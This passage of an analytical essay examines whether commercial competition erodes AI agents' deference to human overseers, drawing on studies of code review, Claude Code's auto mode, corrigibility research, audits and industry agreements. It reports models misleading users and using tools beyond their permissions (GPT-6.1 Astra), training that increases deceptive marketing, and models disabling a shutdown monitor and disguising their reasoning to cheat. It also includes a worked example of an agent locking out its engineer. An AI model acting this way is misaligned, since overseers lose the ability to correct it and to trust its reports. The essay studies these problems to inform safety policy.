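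The company saw little harm from reviewing less. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security holes, outages and code that nobody can maintain, so He and colleagues do not rule out a slow drop in quality, though they do rule out a sudden one. They also consider the company unusually well suited to AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains and less pressure on their reviewers.

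AI-written changes that humans reviewed took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Late in the study, the company began letting an automated reviewer approve some changes. The agents' overseers had decided to review their work less often, but nothing in the records suggests that the agents had become less willing to accept correction.

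### Who goes unreviewed in public code

Open-source projects show a similar trend, though its cause is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a review from a human other than the author, roughly the same as in early 2024, before agents were in use. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, which suggests a few very productive people account for it.

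The heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, had their work reviewed less than 30% of the time, but their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024. People who already worked with little review may have been the keenest to automate. The detection method finds only AI use that leaves a trace, so some of the work counted as human was probably AI-written.

In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests written by a human and an AI tool together closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes written by humans alone. This is worrying because work by people who don't know the code normally needs the most scrutiny, although the tasks may also have been easier.

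Other data point to more scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but more comments and longer delays. These findings are compatible with less review overall. Reviewers may spend longer on each agent-written change they open, which gives teams a reason to open fewer of them.

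Developers also use AI to reduce the work of reviewing code. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand changes or guide their review. The survey found no sign that this removed the difficulty of handling more changes, though its data are correlational. Making checks easier can also make users overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned screen for checking an agent's work. Users were slightly faster and no more accurate, but their confidence rose by about half a standard deviation, and it rose most when they accepted a wrong answer. A company that measured only the time saved would miss this overconfidence.

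### Which questions users switch off

Anthropic published the most detailed data on how people oversee an agent at work in its February 2026 study of Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

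Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, these users want less deference but still rely on the agent to stop when told.

The figures don't show that watching an agent catches mistakes in time, as approving its actions beforehand can. Delegation may also rise partly because people who dislike letting an agent run alone quit long before their 750th session.

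Claude Code also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In a sample of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% and asked for approval before an action in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

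Later figures suggest why people tolerate some questions and disable others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of its plans. A question is only useful if the answer might be no, so asking about plans is far more useful than asking about single actions, and it interrupts the user much less. Users who seem to want more autonomous agents may often just want fewer pointless questions.

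Interviews and a survey support this interpretation. The software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) would grant a permission in one setting and refuse it in another, and they granted permissions more readily when the risk was low and the agent stayed within a particular folder. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of agents in nine areas of life. Many were happy for an agent to do most of the work but wanted to stay involved or make the final decision. People who expected to save money wanted more automation. These are stated preferences, though, and people who say they want to make the final decision may still cancel a product that often requests their approval.

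### A classifier in the engineer's place

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which requires less human approval, the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks each action before Claude Code takes it and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude Code then looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval.

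Auto mode began as the default for individual and team plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that starts in auto mode on every plan. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, offers a similar automatic review mode, so both companies evidently believe that customers want such modes.

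Many customers had already chosen a cruder form of autonomy. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about business customers, that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

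Anthropic also argues that the manual checks were not protecting people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

In the earlier migration example, asking an engineer who caught 80% of the bad changes and blocked 10% of the good ones was worth about 0.3 per migration. If the engineer instead catches 13.6% of the bad changes and blocks 3% of the good ones, in line with the rate at which users reject permission requests, asking is worth about 0.04. At a catch rate of 5%, asking does slightly more harm than good, even before counting the engineer's time.

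The testers had less reason to be careful than the shop's engineer would, because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic reports that auto mode also did better in real use. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their mode, and flagged sessions may not be typical. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe actions the classifier blocked in the study, so the net benefit is unknown.

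The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of AI tools, accepted that asking people to approve actions all day doesn't work. However, Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims and pointed out that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also described an attack that disguises a malicious software package as part of a routine test, and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it.

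If Anthropic's figures are right, customers who switch to auto mode get fewer accidents as well as fewer interruptions, which would benefit a shop owner. Auto mode also moves decisions from the customer to a classifier made by the same company as the agent. The customer can still interrupt the agent or return to manual approval, but someone who no longer sees the agent's requests has fewer chances to notice that its behaviour is changing.

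### Models trained to win customers

Competition may also change what developers train their models to do. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes training two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. Each model wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. Another language model played 20 people with different backgrounds, who chose between the messages and gave their reasons. The researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred and, in a second method, also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

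They then compared each trained model with its original version on new material and used another language model to flag misleading or harmful messages. The table gives results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference to the audience's choice.

| Task and behaviour | Model | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
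| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also tested for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across all the tests, misbehaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

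The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation was an increase in flagged posts from 1.7% to 4.8% of the total.

Deception and success did not always go together. Llama won more often on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while barely gaining customers. The results show that training for approval can make a model less honest without anyone intending it, but they don't establish how much of the extra success came from dishonesty. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its advantage extended beyond simulated customers.

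The experiment measures honesty, not deference. Its models have no overseer who might stop or retrain them, and nobody asks them to wait. It is more relevant to the case where Firm A's agent words its questions to get a yes. If Firm A trained its agent on how often engineers approve its requests, the engineers would play the same role as El and Zou's simulated customers. The agent could then keep asking just as often, but with less informative questions. No one appears to have tested this.

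### What developers gave up and what they held back

Developers' decisions in 2026 give mixed evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect in February, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race models would predict this kind of condition.

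Yet OpenAI has paused training more than once. In August, it said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. It then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant case because its main attraction was autonomy. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. According to the Hungarian news report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026), OpenAI designed it to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes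 tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

OpenAI halted the launch of GPT‑6.1 Astra because the model fell short "in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to the user, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*. The developer selected in favour of staying in scope before any customer could choose, by turning down a more autonomous product that didn't respect its overseer's limits.

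OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful then. The Citizen reports that its agents had entered US government sites and an Australian health database without authorisation, and that it had apologised for how it handled the Australian breach. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it along with other AI companies. A developer bears more of the harm when failures are public and affect outsiders, and has much less pressure to be careful when a fault only inconveniences a customer or the customer never discovers it.

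The standard may also have been relative. Origo reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released, also acted outside its assigned task in some simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra respected more safety limits overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas some safety measures had worsened again in GPT-6.1 Astra. A rule against getting worse would stop deference from declining between versions if the tests could detect the decline.

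OpenAI may still use the underlying model for further training. Whether its successor really stays in scope, or has only learned to do so in the tests its predecessor failed, will depend on how OpenAI corrects it. The pauses and the cancelled release show that a leading developer can hold back a product, but how much it loses by doing so is unclear because nobody has published how many customers OpenAI lost.

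### The number nobody has measured

No published study appears to measure how much growth an AI product gains or loses by deferring when everything else is equal. A study by He and colleagues comes close to measuring how much output is lost to review, but it compares developers before and after they started using AI, rather than deferring agents with autonomous ones. El and Zou compare two competitors that are nearly identical except for one trait, but that trait isn't deference.

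Anthropic says that auto-mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If approving actions by hand caused the whole difference, it would reduce output by 20%, which equals the larger of the two handicaps in the share model. But the difference probably reflects the users as much as the setting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were outproducing their colleagues by nearly two standard deviations before they adopted the tools. If keen programmers are also quicker to choose auto mode, that could account for most or all of the 25%.

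A study has to track customers' choices to measure the handicap, s, because even a reliable figure for output would not determine it. Customers may ignore a small difference in output or, as is possible in the share model, react to it far more strongly than its size suggests.

A developer could measure s with an experiment that randomly assigns new customers to different versions of the same agent at the same price. One version would ask before every action, another would ask only about plans and irreversible actions, and a third would rely on an automated check. The developer should assign each company as a whole to one version, because colleagues share code and copy one another's settings. After a year, it would compare renewals and spending. If spending grew to 1.14 times its initial level among customers whose agents asked before every action, and to 1.20 times among the others, s would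 be 0.05.

The middle version matters because the handicap may depend heavily on which questions an agent asks. Because users reject so many plans, an agent that asks only about plans might lose no customers, or even gain some. The developer would also need to check whether the agent asked its questions honestly. Independent engineers with full information could review a sample of approved requests and count how many they would have refused.

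The experiment would have to be large. If 90% of customers normally renew and deferring lowers this to 85.5%, detecting the difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 830 customers in each group. Spending varies much more than renewal, so detecting a 5% difference in spending would take about 6,300 customers in each group if its standard deviation were as large as its average. Only the largest developers could run such a trial, and they would have commercial reasons to keep the result to themselves.

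Anthropic may already have the data for a weaker test. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, but stayed optional for a time on enterprise plans and on other companies' cloud platforms. He and colleagues used a similar staggered change to study AI adoption. Anthropic could check whether renewals and spending rose first where the default changed first. The comparison would not be clean, because large companies differ from individual users, people who had already chosen a default kept it, and Anthropic stopped charging many users for the automated check only a week before the default changed.

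Evidence across companies would be even more useful, because customers who change a product's settings haven't left for a rival. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records information about 30 widely used agents, including their autonomy and control. If researchers updated such records every few months and matched them with sales, they could see whether products that ask users for permission more often grow more slowly. But with only 30 products, they could hardly separate the effect of a permission step from that of a better model or a lower price.

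All of these methods would miss rare accidents. Suppose agents acting alone cause one disaster per 10,000 customers a year. A one-year trial with 6,300 customers in the autonomous group would have a 53% chance of recording none, in which case it would measure only the drawbacks of deference. To estimate how much harm deference prevents, developers would have to pool their accident records, including near misses in which an engineer's refusal prevented an accident.

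## What could keep deferring systems competitive?

In the payoff example, deference benefits the developer only if it bears more than half of the harm. Halving the cost of deference from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers that break-even share to a quarter. Courts and insurers can also raise the share the developer bears. The two changes together can make deference worthwhile even when neither is enough alone. A developer that bears 30% of the harm loses 0.02 by choosing deference at the old cost, and one that bears none loses 0.025 at the new cost. With a 30% share and the new cost, the developer gains 0.005 by choosing deference.

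People can also leave the payoffs alone and correct more of the systems that have stopped deferring. In the share model, deferring systems eventually make up 16% of the total if 1% of deferring lineages stop deferring each generation, people correct 1% of the non-deferring ones, and developers bear none of the harm. Halving the payoff lost by deferring raises that share to 26%. Leaving that loss unchanged and correcting 10% of non-deferring lineages each generation raises it to 86%.

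### Making correction cheap to accept

Hudson addresses the cost of accepting correction. The method, called the corrigibility transformation, turns an agent's existing goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. It has three steps:

1. The agent gets its reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out. The reward is its own forecast of how well the action will serve the original goal in the long run. A later update can't take this reward away, but the forecast still favours actions that block updates.
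2. The agent gets a free way to refuse any update. Locking people out or hiding a fault is then wasted effort.
3. Each action earns what the agent forecasts it would achieve if the agent refused updates, whether or not it does refuse. Accepting updates earns a small bonus on top.

Suppose finishing the migration as planned is worth 10 by the agent's original goal. There is an even chance that the engineer will send a correction, which would reduce that value to 4. Locking her out first takes time worth 1, and the bonus is 0.5.

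| What the agent does | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Migrates, refuses corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Migrates, accepts corrections | 7 | 10.5 |
| Locks the engineer out, refuses corrections | 9 | 9 |
| Locks the engineer out, would accept corrections | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent does best under its original goal by refusing corrections. If the firm forbids refusal, the agent does best by locking the overseer out. A large reward for each correction would give it a reason to provoke corrections. After the transformation, the agent does best by continuing the migration and accepting any correction the overseer sends. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept corrections, so it gains nothing by provoking them.

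Hudson tested this in a small grid world where agents had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in about 90% of runs, while agents trained in four other ways did so in fewer than 10%. In one version of the test, agents that had no way to refuse shutdown pressed a button to disable it in about 80% of runs.

In a second experiment, three language models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt included a warning that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat 92% of the time, so the transformed goal made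 them easier to catch and stop but no more honest about the task. Because the experiment relied on instructions in a prompt, it doesn't show that the disposition would survive training that rewards finishing tasks.

Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until someone sends an update, and that no other corrigible goal does better. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival, and that an action has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has. Hudson expects breaches of the second assumption to mostly help corrigible agents, because people would cooperate with them more readily. The agent must also lose at least a little by sabotaging the update channel, or it has no reason to avoid doing so. An extension covers agents that build other agents, but it assumes that developers can list the actions that would create incorrigible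 ones.

If the result holds for commercial products, it weakens the link between losing deference and losing corrigibility. The transformed agent doesn't have to ask first, so it could change the shop's live database as quickly as Firm B's agent and still stop as soon as the engineer objected. Customers who dislike waiting would have no reason to avoid it. The main drawback, which Hudson acknowledges, is that an agent can do serious damage before anyone requests an update. The suggested remedy is to combine the transformation with incentives for cautious action, but caution will often mean waiting, which brings back some of the competitive disadvantage.

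### Ranking deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, describes an agent that puts deference far ahead of doing its task. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: wait for approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects and do its task. It scores +1 on the first objective for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. The weights on the objectives differ so much that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. The agent's best policy is therefore to wait for approval of every action whenever it can.

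The paper reports no experiments, so the commercial cost is unknown, but a rough example suggests it could be high. If a migration takes 200 actions and the engineer needs 15 seconds to approve or reject each one, she spends 50 minutes reviewing them. At the 3% rejection rate that Anthropic found for single actions, she would reject about six.

Asking so many questions could also undermine one of the paper's guarantees. The agent will wait even if the overseer is careless, but the proof that it does more good than harm assumes an overseer who stops every action she should expect to be harmful. In Anthropic's study, testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 prompts. A developer could respond by treating a whole plan as one action, so that the agent asks only once. The ranking would then protect the engineer's approval of the plan, but not her control over the steps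 within it.

The proof for jobs with several steps is also limited to agents that barely look ahead. It requires each safety margin to exceed a bound that depends on γ, the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. The smallest margin is always less than α₄, the weight on avoiding side effects, and the bound is always more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), so the proof can apply only if γ is below one ninth. Customers want agents that can plan a migration, which requires looking further ahead. Such agents might still behave well, but this proof doesn't establish it.

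### Asking only about the riskiest changes

Most of the benefit of asking the overseer may come from a few questions. Suppose an agent asks about a fifth of its changes, which takes about a fifth of the time that asking about every change would. If it picks the riskiest changes, it might prevent 80% of the expected harm, compared with 20% if it picks at random.

| System | Developer's payoff if it bears no harm | Developer's payoff if it bears 30% | Payoff to society |
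|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about everything | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Asks about the riskiest fifth | 0.99 | 0.984 | 0.97 |
| Asks about a random fifth | 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.91 |
| Never asks | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Society does best when the agent asks its overseer about the riskiest fifth of its actions, and this earns the developer more than never asking if the developer bears at least an eighth of the harm. But asking about a random fifth also earns the developer more than asking about everything, even though it is worse for society. Competition will therefore favour agents that ask less, whether or not they choose their questions well.

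An agent needs to judge both how much is at stake and how sure it is, and a single misunderstanding can make both judgements wrong. Suppose the agent mistakes the refund records for an old backup. It will think that deleting them would do little harm and see no reason for doubt, so it won't check with its overseer first.

Developers can reduce this risk by giving the agent less choice about when to ask. A fixed rule could require approval for any deletion, payment or change to access rights, however confident the agent is. The engineer could also check a random sample of the changes the agent made without asking. If one in 200 of them should have prompted a question, a sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such change. An agent can still cause damage in ways the rule doesn't cover, and checking a sample only helps if the engineer recognises the error. Both safeguards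 add some delay, though far less than asking about everything.

### Making developers pay for the harm

Suppose a court makes Firm B pay for every set of refund records its agent deletes. Firm B then has a reason to restore the permission step, but also a reason to make it a formality. If approval moves the blame to the customer, the easiest way for Firm B to protect itself is to have the agent ask a vague question that a busy engineer will approve. Courts could limit this by counting an approval only if the agent had explained what might go wrong. They would then have to judge whether the question was honest, which engineers also find difficult.

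Liability also has little effect on harm too large for a developer to pay for. In the earlier example, there was a one in a million chance of a 100,000 loss, but bankruptcy capped the developer's share at 1%. Compulsory insurance could change this. If the developer had to insure the full loss, a fair premium would be 0.10 per generation, and the developer would bear all of the expected harm even if no disaster ever happened. Cover for 30,000 would make it bear 30%, which is enough only if the cost of deference has been halved.

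But the insurer has to be able to tell which systems defer. Suppose half of them do and the insurer charges everyone the average premium of 0.05. A developer with a deferring system keeps 0.90 and its rival keeps 0.95, so insurance has not narrowed the gap. Insurers could learn the difference from pooled accident records if there were enough ordinary accidents. They would have much less evidence about a disaster that has never happened.

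### What an auditor would find

Regulators can make developers look for faults before anyone suffers a loss. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first US state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Annual audits begin in January 2028 for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

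Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to verification, but the auditor mainly verifies procedure. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law. These requirements don't include testing whether an agent stops when told.

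An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, comes closer. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. If a model deceives its developer outside a test to subvert the developer's controls, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 72 hours. Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, and developers may not make the auditors' pay depend on the result. An auditor could therefore check a test of deference if the developer had promised to run one.

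The law also defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, so a shop's lost refund records fall far below that threshold. Levi and colleagues give the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, small compared with a 5% handicap.

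The European Union's AI Act more directly empowers the European Commission, which can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, request access to it and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Officials could use this power to test whether an agent words its questions to get a yes, but the Act doesn't require them to. Cooley groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws, which generally have developers assess and disclose how they handle risk.

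Whether auditors test behaviour or read documents could matter more than how often they visit. Suppose they visit each developer once a year, a generation lasts four months, and developers correct half of the lineages that auditors flag. If auditors run tests and catch 60% of the lineages that have stopped deferring, 10% of those lineages would return to deferring each generation. If auditors rely on documents and catch 6%, only 1% would return. In the share model with a 5% handicap, 86% of systems would defer with test-based audits and 16% with document-based audits.

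According to the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade association called the Computer & Communications Industry Association has objected that there are no accredited auditors or agreed methods for such work. That is a good reason to begin developing tests before 2028, but not an argument against auditing itself. Nayebi identifies a more permanent limit, which is that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever stop being corrigible. An auditor can efficiently check a fixed number of steps, in theory while keeping the developer's model secret. An audit could therefore show that an agent deferred throughout a test of a certain length, but the result would soon be outdated if the developer released a new version every month.

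### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could follow its models from one version to the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, along with industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment.

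On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Like the Illinois law, it focuses on how a company governs itself, and an auditor could approve those arrangements without testing whether an agent defers to its overseer.

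The clearest sign of what outside evaluators can do came in November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. Two months before the finding, Anthropic's Amodei had called for a slower pace. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that METR's review was separate from Anthropic's September commitment and had begun well before it. He mentioned the embedded evaluators only as part of that commitment, not as people already at work.

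McCandlish also said that Anthropic had removed a lot from the published report, which makes METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The second reason is serious, since an evaluator who publishes everything might intensify the race. But testing deference requires revealing much less than studying research speed does. An evaluator could publish how often engineers with full information would have refused requests that real users approved, without disclosing how the developer trained the model.

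Amodei hopes that competition will spread good practices. He wrote in a second essay on pacing that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Those companies, he wrote, then become more interested in those practices. Employees would in effect be selecting for safety, and they can see more of a developer's work than its customers can. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name whatever practice they think will get them hired. The blogger's larger objection is that Anthropic draws others into a race to build more powerful AI while it tries to lead a race to build it responsibly.

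thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists moves by Anthropic that would speed up the race, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, and quotes the company as saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly choices in the other direction, such as delaying a model called Mythos and not selling to companies based in China. These choices show that a developer will sometimes accept a handicap, but one that believes safety depends on being first has a reason to limit how large a handicap it accepts.

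### A common pace, and who stays outside it

Agreeing on a common pace would address the race directly, but slowing everyone down is not enough. In the model by Han and colleagues, when unsafe teams have a 50% speed advantage, safe development spreads without help only if the risk of disaster is above 78%. Cutting that advantage to 1% would lower the threshold only to 67%, because the first team to finish would still take the whole prize. If the agreement instead made all teams finish together, an unsafe team would get the same half of the prize as a safe one and would risk losing it, so safe development would be the better choice at almost any level of risk. An agreed date for releasing a new model could therefore do more than a general promise to slow down.

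Firms and countries outside an agreement can still gain from it. Suppose developers with 90% of the market agree to keep deferring and accept a 5% handicap, while the rest do neither. The members lose their majority after about 43 generations, or 14 years if a generation lasts four months. With a 20% handicap, they lose it in a little over three years. Members who foresee this may leave early, which would make the agreement collapse much sooner.

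One answer is to apply the rules to every developer that sells in a market, instead of only to members. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill does this by barring any large developer, wherever it is based, from deploying a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. An outsider can then avoid the rules only by giving up customers in the state. This works less well against a foreign army or a company that uses its agents only internally, because neither needs access to the market. A developer below the $500 million threshold could also sell a less deferential agent and grow quickly before any audit applied to it.

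Governments could avoid the problem of outsiders by allowing only one or two developers to build the most capable systems. A developer without rivals can let its agents wait for an overseer without losing customers. But it also has less reason to look after those agents, since customers who discover that an agent's questions are misleading have nowhere else to go. If all its products descended from one model, a single hidden fault could affect every user at once.

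Corrigibility makes it more important who holds this power. Hudson warns that an agent that accepts updates will also accept ones that turn it from serving society to serving a few private interests, and recommends limits on who may send updates and what those updates may change. A public body could enforce such limits on a monopoly and might find one company easier to inspect than ten. But the whole economy would depend on that company, and the public body would have no competing developer to turn to if the company refused to cooperate.
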